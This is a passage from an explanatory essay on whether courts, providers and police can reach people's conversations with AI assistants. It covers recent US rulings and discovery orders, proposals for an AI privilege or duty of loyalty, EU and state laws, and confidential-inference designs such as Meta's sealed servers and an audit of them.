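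The courts disagree, though, about how much confidentiality users can expect. Rakoff thought the provider's policy left Heppner with no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The Colorado court accepted that providers collect data for training, but held that this "does not eliminate all expectations of privacy or automatically waive protections". The Colorado court's view fits contextual integrity better because it doesn't treat sharing information with one recipient as sharing it with everyone.

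All four rulings come from trial-level judges and don't bind other courts. The plaintiffs in *Assini* intend to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). None of the three favorable rulings would help someone who confided in an assistant before anticipating a lawsuit, because work-product protection covers only material prepared for litigation.

### Other people's chats in the copyright lawsuits

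Heppner, Warner and Recchio were all parties to their cases, but in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, lawyers sought the conversations of users who had nothing to do with the dispute. *The New York Times* and other news organisations allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and they asked for the conversations to find out how often.

#### The order to keep deleted chats

On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The news organisations suing OpenAI feared that evidence of copying was disappearing. The order meant that OpenAI kept conversations even after users deleted them. OpenAI explained the order publicly on 5 June, in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), so for about three weeks users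 could have deleted conversations without any notice from the company that it was keeping them.

One user tried to join the case to object, calling the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang refused. "It is not," she wrote. "The judiciary is not a law enforcement agency." The article *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users* also quotes Corynne McSherry, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who warned that police and private litigants would soon seek chat histories from OpenAI, as they already seek search histories from other companies. Wang was right that storing a chat for a lawsuit isn't surveillance by the police. But unlike a deleted chat, a stored one is available to whoever obtains the next order.

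OpenAI argued to Judge Sidney Stein, who reviews Wang's orders, that having to keep the data violated its privacy promises. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that Stein pointed to the user agreement, which allowed OpenAI to keep data for legal reasons.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If the mother in the example disclosure had deleted her message in the United States that July, OpenAI would still have had to keep it after the September cutoff.

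#### The order to hand over 20 million logs

The news organisations also wanted to examine ordinary conversations. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million logs after removing identifying details, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported. The logs date from December 2022 to November 2024 and don't include temporary or deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

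OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of these conversations had nothing to do with the claims. On that figure, the number that might be relevant is:

> 20,000,000 × 0.01% = 2,000 at most

The lawyers would receive nearly 20 million unrelated conversations along with those 2,000. Nobody has published a breakdown of the sample, but at the rates Mireshghallah and colleagues found in WildChat, it would include about 820,000 conversations about healthcare and 400,000 about emotions or mental health.

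OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. On 5 January 2026, Stein upheld Wang's rejection of this offer (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). One reasonable objection to the offer is that if one party controls the search, the other can't check what it missed, as Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) points out. The unrelated conversations are also needed to estimate how often copying occurs, since 2,000 possible instances would be a much higher rate in 20,000 chats than in 20 million.

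Stein thought the safeguards were sufficient. Wang had approved a sample from tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the lawyers could do with the text. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Stein also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phone calls the government had wiretapped, because the users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. That fairly separates ordinary use from secret interception, but it doesn't show that users agreed to let the *Times*'s lawyers read their chats, just as visiting a clinic doesn't show that a patient agreed to let those lawyers read their medical records.

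In *Heppner*, Rakoff quoted Stein's January ruling for the idea that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they "voluntarily disclosed" to an AI platform. But Stein's ruling concerned anonymized logs under a protective order, while Heppner's notes were under his own name and went to his prosecutors.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The parties had to agree on how to remove identifying details from these logs too, according to an excerpt from the order in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

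#### Who speaks for the users

*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* quotes OpenAI's argument that its users had "no stake in this case and no opportunity to defend their information". It also quotes OpenAI accusing the news organisations of hypocrisy, because they had refused to disclose their own employees' chats, saying these might contain sensitive information. The accusation has some force, since other users' chats might contain sensitive information too.

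OpenAI, which had kept the users' conversations, was therefore their only advocate. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop the plaintiffs from getting evidence of copying. Its arguments may still be right, but a judge has good reason to discount them, and users suffer if that happens. A court could instead appoint an independent lawyer to argue for users, as courts sometimes do for children and others who can't speak for themselves.

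### The Tumbler Ridge logs

OpenAI again argued for secrecy in the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, this time for the ChatGPT logs of a single user, the deceased shooter Jesse Van Rootselaar. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in northern California ordered most of the logs made public, with the release due on 8 December.

American court records are normally open, so OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had to give specific, compelling reasons for secrecy that outweighed the public's interest in access. The Canadian Press reports that Corley found they hadn't given any. She called a blanket request for secrecy "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already published many of the conversations.

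She allowed the plaintiffs' request for narrow redactions of advice about explosives and other weapons. She refused their request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue in the suits is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation there, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it.

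This ruling is easier to defend than the production of 20 million logs. The conversations are the main evidence of what the company's product did, and families who lost children want to know whether it helped the killer. Secrecy would have protected OpenAI at least as much as anybody's privacy. But publishing the logs, unlike giving them to the court, makes everyone a recipient. Anything Van Rootselaar wrote about relatives or classmates may become public with the rest, and those people might not know they appear in the logs or that they could object.

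#### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots

OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that limits when companies may disclose the messages they hold. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That finding decided a dispute about secrecy and doesn't rule out that the Act could apply.

The Act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so litigants who want the contents of someone's emails generally have to ask the person who wrote or received them. If the Act covers assistants, the same should be true of chats. If it doesn't, only the ordinary limits on discovery and the provider's willingness to object protect them. Fischer cancelled the subpoena to OpenAI in *Assini* without mentioning the Act.

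The wording fits assistants badly. One part covers services that let people send messages to each other, but the mother writes to the provider's own software. Another part covers companies that store or process data for customers, which describes an assistant better, but it protects the contents only if the company has no authority to access them for any other purpose. A provider whose terms allow it to train on chats or use them to choose ads may not qualify. Uses that seem harmless because nobody outside the company reads the chats could therefore remove the user's legal protection against outsiders reading them.

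The Act also requires the police to get a warrant to compel disclosure of recently stored messages, but allows weaker orders for some older material. OpenAI has a stricter policy of requiring a warrant for all content, and it honors police requests to preserve data under the Act. These practices do not oblige a court to find that the Act covers OpenAI's service.

### The Irish route for European users

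OpenAI Ireland, a separate company under Irish law, provides ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Irish police need an order authorized by a judge to get any user data, including the account details that American agencies can get with a subpoena. Police elsewhere, including in the United States, must generally go through the Irish authorities, for example under a treaty on legal assistance. Civil litigants must serve their demands on the Irish company under EU rules or an international convention.

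Under the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is also enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. This favors the user, because a court in her own legal system must normally approve the disclosure. Getting that approval takes time, which matters if someone is in danger, so both OpenAI companies have an exception for emergencies.

The 2025 preservation order showed the limits of this protection. OpenAI kept Europeans' deleted chats for months because an American judge had ordered it to, despite its commitment under EU law to delete them.

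### The example disclosure in a custody dispute

Suppose the mother's former husband asks a family court for custody of their son. He suspects she is drinking, and his lawyer demands that she hand over all her conversations with AI assistants since the start of the year about alcohol or the child.

The conversation about the drive to school is plainly relevant, because the judge has to decide what is best for the child. Her lawyer can object that the demand is too broad, but probably can't keep that message out of evidence. If she had told a therapist, she could have claimed privilege, but courts recognize no such privilege for conversations with an assistant. A therapist's notes might also contain only one sentence about the drive, while the chat log has her exact words and when she wrote them.

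Once she expects a custody case, she has a duty to keep relevant records, and a judge could penalize her for deleting the conversation. Deleting it also would not stop the lawyer from asking her under oath whether she has driven her son after drinking. She could refuse to answer if the truth might incriminate her, but in many states a judge in a civil case may hold her silence against her.

Some of her chats might be protected. If she had no lawyer and asked the assistant to help her prepare for the custody hearing, she could cite *Warner* and *Assini*. If she had a lawyer and did this on her own initiative, her husband's side would cite *Heppner*. Neither line of cases covers what she wrote on the night of her relapse, because she was asking for help, not preparing a case, so she would have a better chance of protecting her draft arguments than those messages.

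The husband's lawyer might ask OpenAI for the chat logs instead. The company would probably tell him to ask the mother first, and would notify her before disclosing anything. The husband could avoid these procedures by opening her account on a tablet they once shared and photographing the screen. That may be illegal, but family judges don't always exclude evidence that a spouse obtained improperly.

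Courts generally admit a person's own statements as evidence against her, as long as there is reason to believe she made them. With chat logs, someone else may have used the account, or the message may have been a joke or part of a story. ChatGPT may also have saved a memory such as "struggles with alcohol", but a judge shouldn't treat those words as her admission because the software generated them.

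The judge can limit the harm by first reading the conversations privately and releasing only those about drinking while caring for the child. Canada's Supreme Court similarly limited access in *M. (A.) v. Ryan*. The mother's questions about her faith, her debts or a new partner would then stay private unless they were relevant to her son's welfare. Her chats might help her if they showed that she stopped driving and looked for treatment the next morning.

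### The four questions and the need for evidence

If a user had confided in a person rather than an AI assistant, whether a court could obtain what she said would depend on who that person was. A priest would refuse to reveal it, and a lawyer would normally claim privilege. A therapist would try to claim privilege but might have to disclose it anyway. A friend would have to testify if the court called him. Disclosure in court doesn't serve the purpose for which she spoke, but that is true of nearly all evidence used against the person who produced it.

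The answer therefore depends mostly on who benefits and who is harmed. Courts need evidence to decide correctly, and some of the people it helps are weaker than those who want secrecy. A child may be safer if the judge knows about the drinking. A defendant may prove his innocence with a time-stamped chat, and families suing a provider can hardly show what its assistant told a user without the logs. The mother would also have an unfair advantage if she could deny drinking in court while her own account of it stayed hidden.

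Few people would probably stop confiding in AI assistants if they knew their chat logs could be used in court. Research on therapy suggests that a remote chance of testimony has little effect on whether people confide, and most users never expect to be in court. But a lawyer will probably warn a client in a custody dispute not to discuss her drinking with an assistant, so she may lose that source of help when she most needs it.

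These considerations support disclosure when one side in a real dispute seeks particular conversations, the user can object, and a judge can limit what the other side reads. They support it much less when the user is not involved in the case. Users whose chats are in the copyright sample gain nothing from being included, and they bear a small risk that someone will recognize them from what they described, even with the names removed.

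The news organisations still need a way to measure copying without OpenAI controlling the process. The court could appoint an independent expert to search the logs on OpenAI's systems, using methods that both sides had tested on a small sample. The expert would give the lawyers the totals and the conversations that appeared to reproduce an article. This would be slower, and the plaintiffs might miss kinds of copying that nobody had thought to search for. To reduce that risk, the court could let them propose further searches as they learned more, without giving them 20 million people's conversations to read.

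## Proposals for a legal privilege or a duty of loyalty

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants people who confide in an assistant to have a legal privilege like the one that protects a therapist's patients. Other proposals would restrict what the provider may do with a conversation outside court.

### What OpenAI has asked for

Altman raised the idea of an "AI privilege" in a June 2025 post, while OpenAI was fighting the order to keep deleted chats. In July he told the podcaster Theo Von that people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach. He called it "very screwed up" that a lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce those conversations, the news site Quartz reported. In September he wrote that society protects what people tell doctors and lawyers because this serves everyone's interest, and that conversations with AI need "the same level of protection" (Quartz's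 *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made the same case in a keynote speech that month, according to Asia Business Daily's *Jason Kwon, OpenAI CSO, Delivers Keynote at GPA on the 17th*. This seems to be the closest OpenAI has come to a formal proposal. The company doesn't appear to have published a draft law, which would have to settle who can waive the privilege and whether it still applies when a child is in danger. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out what OpenAI wanted from Congress, starting with mandatory safety regulation.

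### The academic case

Nils Gilman, a historian, has proposed an "A.I. interaction privilege", arguing that many people treat assistants as private counselors. According to Simple Justice's *Chatbot, The Snitch* (2025), the privilege would keep conversations out of court when the user was seeking advice or working through emotions, and users could mark a session as protected in the app's settings.

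The law professors Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, argue that existing law protects some conversations with chatbots. Attorney-client privilege can cover what a client tells an interpreter or an accountant if the client needs that person's help to get legal advice, even if the client chose the helper without asking the lawyer. They would apply the same test to chatbots. A defendant whose public defender has no time for him might need a chatbot to help organize his account before they meet.

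Courts disagree about how necessary the helper must be. In the leading case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the court asked whether the helper was "necessary, or at least highly useful", while another appeals court required the helper to be "nearly indispensable". Roth and Wexler concede that Bradley Heppner, whose notes made with Claude went to his prosecutors, might have lost under their test too. They point out that federal judges can create a new AI privilege, but want courts to apply the existing rules first.

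Their approach would help the mother only later. If she hired a custody lawyer and used an assistant to prepare for their first meeting, she could argue that she needed the assistant. On the night of her relapse she wasn't preparing to see a lawyer, so the test would not cover that message.

### Robbins's case against

In *Against an AI Privilege*, the law professor Ira Robbins finds four elements in every recognized privilege: a trusting human relationship, a listener with an enforceable duty of confidentiality, a communication made for the protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the loss of evidence. He thinks conversations with AI assistants lack all four.

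A lawyer who betrays a client can lose her licence, but an AI provider's promise of privacy is a contract that the provider can change. Robbins also rejects the argument that an assistant deserves a therapist's privilege because it does some of a therapist's work, noting that nobody proposes a privilege for calculators even though they can do an accountant's sums.

A privilege would also be hard to apply because people use assistants for so many things. A judge would have to decide which parts of a long conversation were therapy and which were meal planning, and Robbins expects people to relabel conversations to get protection. They might also "launder" evidence by pasting a damaging document into a chatbot and then claiming privilege. Ordinary privilege law prevents the simplest form of this, since a client can't protect an existing document by sending it to a lawyer. An AI privilege could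 have the same limit.

Diaries are a harder comparison for supporters. A diary or a talk with a close friend can be as intimate as any chat, but courts can obtain the diary and question the friend. An AI privilege would protect the mother's confession if she typed it to ChatGPT but not if she wrote it in a notebook. A supporter could answer that a notebook doesn't give advice and that no company holds a copy of it. But giving advice makes the assistant more like the friend, whom a court can question. The company's copy is a good reason to restrict the company, but it doesn't explain why her former husband's lawyer should get the notebook and not the chat.

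Robbins's argument about duties is less decisive than he suggests. Software can't owe anyone a duty, but the company that runs it can, and a legislature could impose one. His objection is therefore stronger against a privilege for today's assistants than against one for a provider that had accepted enforceable duties. Robbins prefers laws that limit how long providers keep sensitive conversations and how they use them, with court access supervised by a judge.

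#### A shield for the provider

A privilege could also protect a provider from lawsuits over its own product. Mashable's *Health chatbots could pave the way for ‘AI privilege’ in court* (2026) gives the example that a company accused of misleading people about their health might withhold the chats that prove it. "We don't want a situation where there's just a pure liability shield," the privacy lawyer Lily Li told Mashable.

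Attorney-client privilege survives the client's death. If a similar privilege had covered Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting might have needed a waiver from the killer's estate, or an exception for people planning crimes, to learn what the chatbot had told her.

A law could avoid much of this by giving the privilege to the user and barring the provider from invoking it in a suit about its own conduct. Users who sued could then waive it for their own chats. But a regulator investigating how an assistant responds to suicidal users needs many people's conversations and can't ask each of them for a waiver, so the law would also need to let regulators examine such records confidentially.

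### Wigmore's conditions and the mother's message

A Canadian court could test the mother's message against Wigmore's four conditions, all of which it would have to meet.

**She spoke in confidence.** The mother probably assumed nobody else would read her message, but the provider's terms allowed staff to review it and courts to obtain it. Roth and Wexler think the law should ask whether a client took reasonable steps to keep a communication secret. They note that someone who confides in a person posing as a lawyer keeps the privilege, and that clients needn't study the technical fine print of an online service. By that standard the condition arguably holds, though more weakly than if she had used a temporary chat.

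**The relationship depends on confidentiality.** This condition probably fails. Altman's own evidence is that people already tell ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives, and they do so without a privilege. The mother did too. It matters how many others would stay silent, because a privilege hides conversations that would have taken place anyway as well as those it encourages. In an invented example, 1,000 parents would tell an assistant about their drinking if a privilege protected them, and 900 would do so without one:

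> extra parents who seek help = 1,000 − 900 = 100
>
> confessions that courts could otherwise have obtained = 900

If only 100 would confide without the privilege, the privilege leads 900 more parents to seek help and deprives the courts of 100 confessions. Nobody has measured this for assistants. Research on therapy suggests that the first case is closer to the truth for people who don't expect a lawsuit, and the second may be closer for a parent whose lawyer has just warned her about chat logs.

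The community is divided on whether to foster the relationship. Arizona's House of Representatives voted 53 to 4 for an AI privilege in February 2026, but several states have restricted AI therapy. The American Psychological Association has urged Congress to stop chatbots from presenting themselves as psychologists. Many people might be glad that the mother could turn to an assistant at one in the morning but not want her to rely on it instead of treatment.

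**Disclosure would do more harm than good.** In the custody case, this condition probably fails too, because the message is some of the best evidence about the child's safety. In the copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspapers' lawyers would learn almost nothing about copying from the same message. The result depends on who is asking and why, which is a reason to prefer the Canadian method over a privilege that covers every conversation in every case.

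### Narrower privileges

#### Only health or legal conversations

The law professor Peter Swire told Quartz that he could imagine a privilege in "limited circumstances", where a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a doctor or lawyer. Users would at least know when the protection began. This privilege would not cover the mother, because she used a general-purpose assistant that had announced no such role. Under Gilman's version, she might have marked the session as protected, but only if she had considered the possibility of a lawsuit before typing.

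Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) took a simpler approach. Its single sentence makes a person's communication with an AI privileged if she would have had a privilege when seeking the same advice from a human professional. She wouldn't need to choose a setting, but a judge would have to decide which kind of professional to compare the AI to. Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026) lists Arizona's privileges for lawyers, doctors, clergy and behavioral health professionals, and her message could fit any of the four. Only the behavioral health privilege is listed with an exception for clear and imminent danger to the client or others.

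The bill's sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, saw its brevity as an advantage because courts could work out the details as the technology changed (Sievers, 2026, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*). But until they did, perhaps after years of litigation, users would have the kind of uncertain privilege that the majority in *Jaffee* warned against.

#### Only services that accept professional duties

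Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the advocacy group EPIC suggested to Quartz that protection might extend to vetted models working under licensed professionals. This meets Robbins's strongest objection, because the professional would owe the user a duty and could lose their licence for breaching it. An ordinary ChatGPT account wouldn't qualify. If the mother used a clinic's supervised assistant, she would get the clinic's confidentiality, but the clinician might have to report the drive to school to child welfare officials. Some people would reasonably prefer an assistant with neither the privilege nor the reporting duty.

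#### Only against civil discovery

A third design would stop opponents in lawsuits from obtaining users' conversations but still allow police warrants. It would have kept uninvolved users' conversations out of the copyright case. It would also stop the former husband's lawyer from getting the mother's message, which might harm the child. If the law made an exception for child safety, it would still protect her questions about debt or faith, but not that message, which matters most.

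A qualified privilege would let a judge order disclosure when the need is great enough. Hamza Karoumia's blog *AI & Privacy Protection* proposes that the party seeking a chat should have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it is essential, that no other source exists and that its value as evidence substantially outweighs the loss of privacy. The husband might be unable to prove that no other source exists if a teacher had smelled alcohol on the mother or an alcohol test could settle the matter. If the chat was the only evidence, he would probably get it. This seems the best of the narrower designs for the example disclosure, because it protects her from a search for embarrassing material without hiding a danger to her son. However, she can't know when she types whether a judge would order the chat disclosed.

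### Why a privilege would not stop training or advertising

A legal privilege only limits what can be demanded or used as evidence. Even the broadest AI privilege would therefore still let a provider train a model on the mother's message, have contractors rate her conversation, and use it to choose ads.

An AI privilege alone would stop courts from obtaining a user's confession, but no professional duty would prevent the provider from profiting from it. The social worker in *Jaffee* was in the opposite position, with a duty of confidentiality but no certain privilege.

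The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* argues that it is hard to justify keeping chats from courts while the provider examines them for commercial purposes. A credible privilege might therefore require that the provider be legally forbidden from reading protected conversations, or technically unable to do so. Contextual integrity also supports restricting commercial use before court access, because giving the mother's confession to a court at least serves a public purpose, while using it for advertising does not.

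### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, meaning they must act in the interests of the people who depend on them. The law professor Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies are in a similar position. Their users have to reveal a great deal, can't see what happens to it, and trust the company because it invites them to. Balkin would give these companies duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The duties would be lighter than a doctor's, and a company could still make money from data as long as it didn't betray or manipulate its users.

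TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* applies the idea to AI, especially in health care and therapy. It quotes a court's definition of a fiduciary relationship, in which neither party may "take selfish advantage of his trust". Using the mother's shame to sell her something would clearly breach this duty.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders, so a duty to users would divide their loyalty. They also argued that if a company makes its money by collecting personal data for advertising, its interests fundamentally conflict with those of its users. They thought the duty was too vague to show what companies would have to change, and feared it would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking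 up dominant firms or restricting their business models.

The point about shareholders is the weakest, because directors must obey the law even when it reduces profits. The conflict of interest is more serious, but it varies between assistants, since a provider funded by subscriptions can be loyal to the mother more easily than one funded by advertising.

The main practical problem with a duty of loyalty is that it's vague. It would clearly stop the provider from selling her conversation, but might not stop the provider from training on it. The provider could argue that better models help all its users, and she could answer that a loyal adviser doesn't hand one client's confession to outside contractors for the benefit of the next. Judges might take years to decide. A fiduciary has to obey a valid court order, so the duty wouldn't keep her message from the family court. It could, however,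 require the provider to warn her and object to an excessive demand. A duty of loyalty would also supply the enforceable duty that Robbins finds missing, which would strengthen the case for a privilege later.

### European law on purposes and health data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a more specific test. Under its principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for stated, legitimate purposes and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the company has to consider:

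- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether it is sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption

This is close to a legal version of Nissenbaum's procedure. If a provider collected the mother's message only to answer her, using it to sell advertising would almost certainly be incompatible with that purpose. But a provider can list training and advertising among its purposes from the start. It then needs a separate legal basis for each, though it no longer has to show that they are compatible with answering her.

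The rule on health data is harder to avoid. The GDPR forbids companies to process information about a person's health, religion or sex life unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent to a specific purpose. A relapse into drinking is health information, and accepting general terms of service isn't explicit consent. The rule may also cover conversations that mix sensitive and ordinary information. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects both kinds of data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set if one item is sensitive. By that reasoning, a chat about packed lunches that mentions the mother's drinking deserves the stricter protection. The health rule doesn't cover her debts or her divorce, so protection for those depends more on purpose limitation.

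European law gives her little extra protection in court. The GDPR allows even health data to be used for legal claims, and Robbins notes that it creates no privilege for conversations with AI.

### Bills and laws in the United States

American lawmakers have been much more interested in restricting providers than in creating a privilege. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November, many of them about children or companion apps. The table lists measures that bear on confidentiality. The status of the two Senate bills comes from an August edition of the tracker by Gluck and Fryc.

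| Measure | Effect on confidentiality | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2410 | Privilege where a human professional's client would have one | Passed the House; held in a Senate committee in March 2026; dead in June |
| Utah HB 452 | Mental health chatbots may not sell or share identifiable health information | In force since May 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Safety and disclosure rules for companion chatbots, but no privilege | In force since January 2026 |
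| New Jersey A5607 | Limits on training, targeted ads and profiling | Passed an Assembly committee in October 2026 |
| People-First Chatbot Act (federal) | Consent for training; limits on targeted ads; warrants for police access | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act (federal, S. 4407) | No ads targeted with minors' data; parents can see children's conversations | Passed committee by August 2026 |
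| Youth AI Privacy Act (federal, S. 4199) | Privacy protections for minors | Passed committee by August 2026 |

The Arizona committee held the bill without a vote (BillTrack50, 2026). Utah's law, summarized in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026), probably wouldn't help the mother because she used a general-purpose assistant.

Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* criticizes the CHATBOT Act's family accounts, which would give parents access to their children's conversations. If the mother's son told an assistant that he was afraid to get into the car with her, she might be the first person to read it.

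#### The People-First model

The New Jersey bill and the federal People-First Chatbot Act are based on *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill published by three advocacy groups. Under the model bill, a provider may not use a chat log to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it. The provider may not sell chat logs and generally has to delete them within five years. It may train on an adult's messages only if she consents in response to a separate, specific request. Refusing must take no more steps than agreeing, and the provider may not charge people more or give them worse service for refusing.

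These rules would stop the uses of the mother's message that are hardest to defend, without a judge having to decide what loyalty means. But the definition of "training" excludes changes that address identified risks of harm to users. OpenAI could argue that this exception covers its contractors' work on sycophancy, which would let them keep reading her conversation without her consent. The definition of "selling" also excludes disclosure to companies that process data for the provider.

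The model requires a government entity to get a wiretap warrant before it can compel a provider to produce chats. It isn't clear whether this requirement covers a family judge enforcing the husband's subpoena, and it doesn't stop his lawyer from demanding the messages from the mother herself. The model restricts only compelled access, so a provider could still report a threat voluntarily. EPIC (2026) describes the federal bill more broadly, as preventing companies from giving police access to chat logs without a warrant. If the bill has no emergency exception, it could block reports like the one that led Florida deputies to a threatened woman.

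The model also forbids a chatbot to imply that its output is equivalent to a licensed professional's, and treats any claim that a chat is confidential as a violation. The ban on confidentiality claims is sensible while providers read, keep and disclose conversations, because a false promise might lead people like the mother to confide in a chatbot. But if a provider built an assistant whose conversations it couldn't read, the ban would also prevent it from truthfully telling users that their chats were confidential.

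## Assistants whose provider cannot read the conversation

On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode of its assistant for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that nobody but the user can read these conversations, "not even Meta". In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire (2026) call the protection architectural rather than contractual, because it comes from how Meta built the system, not from a policy Meta can rewrite.

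WhatsApp encrypts messages between people end to end. The sender's phone encrypts each message and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it, so Meta's servers carry text they can't read. The same method can't hide a conversation with an assistant from its provider, because the recipient is the provider's own computer, which has to read the mother's message to answer it. Ordinary chatbots also encrypt messages on their way to the server, but the provider holds the key. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) write in *Mind the Trust Gap* that earlier techniques for hiding the text from the provider either make the answers worse or are several orders of magnitude slower.

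### A model on the user's device

The simplest solution is for the user to download a model and run it on her own phone or laptop instead of the provider's computer. Her device then processes her message, generates the reply and stores the conversation. She can check that the model runs locally by switching off the internet connection and seeing whether the assistant still answers, but she still has to trust that the app won't upload the conversation later.

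The main limit is memory. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and the device has to hold all of them:

> memory = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with 4 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, needs about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a recent phone. A model with 400 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes, too much for a phone. Apple runs smaller models on its devices but sends the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning, to servers.

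A weaker model can be a serious drawback for intimate disclosures. Heavy drinkers who stop suddenly can have seizures, so if the mother asks how to quit drinking tonight, an answer that leaves out that risk could do her more harm than a contractor reading her message.

### A sealed server that shows what it is running

Meta's system runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of a server that the processor seals off from everything else on the machine. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the core of the operating system can't read the environment's memory, and the usual tools for watching a program run don't work inside it.

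The seal alone doesn't protect the user, since Meta could put a program inside it that copies every message. Her phone therefore checks which software the server is running before it sends anything, a step known as remote attestation. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes the process:

1. The phone gets an anonymous credential, which shows that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app but not whose it is.
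2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address. Meta's system picks a server without knowing who is asking.
3. The phone sends a random number. The server's processor, made by AMD, takes a "fingerprint" of the software, a short code that changes if the software does. It signs the fingerprint, the random number and a new encryption key with a secret specific to that chip.
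4. The phone checks the signature. It also checks for proof that the fingerprint is in a log kept by an outside company, Cloudflare.
5. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the message so that only that server can read it. The model replies and the server keeps nothing, so the phone has to send the whole conversation again with each new message.

In the notation used earlier for privacy norms, the phone's rule is roughly:

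> send the message → (the signature is valid) ∧ (the fingerprint is in the log) ∧ (the random number is the one just sent)

The log makes it hard for Meta to secretly run different software for one person. Meta has promised to release the logged programs to eligible researchers, who can look for code that copies messages. The checks take little time. Biderman and colleagues tested a similar protocol and found that the delay was negligible for large models.

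#### What Meta can still see

The sealed server sends Meta filtered error logs and measurements such as processor use. When a feature sends messages over Meta's network after the phone and server have connected, Meta may also see the user's IP address.

Web searches reveal more because, when the model needs current information, it sends Meta a readable search query, which Meta passes to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and doesn't attach the user's identity, but a query that short can still contain an intimate disclosure. For example, "will I lose custody if I drove my son to school after drinking" is 62 characters long. The user can see the queries afterwards or turn searching off in advance.

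#### What can go wrong

*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an audit of the system before launch that found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one, the fingerprint left out some configuration settings, so a malicious employee could have used them to load code that copied every message, and the phone's check would still have passed. In another, the signed report didn't include the phone's random number, so an attacker who broke into a sealed server once could have reused its report and keys on a fake server indefinitely.

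Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and explained why it left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits considers the problems mistakes in implementing a sound idea, but expects other companies to repeat them. The blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) is more pessimistic, although its author believes in the technology. It cites a record of vulnerabilities that grows every year and argues that the infrastructure for attestation doesn't work at scale.

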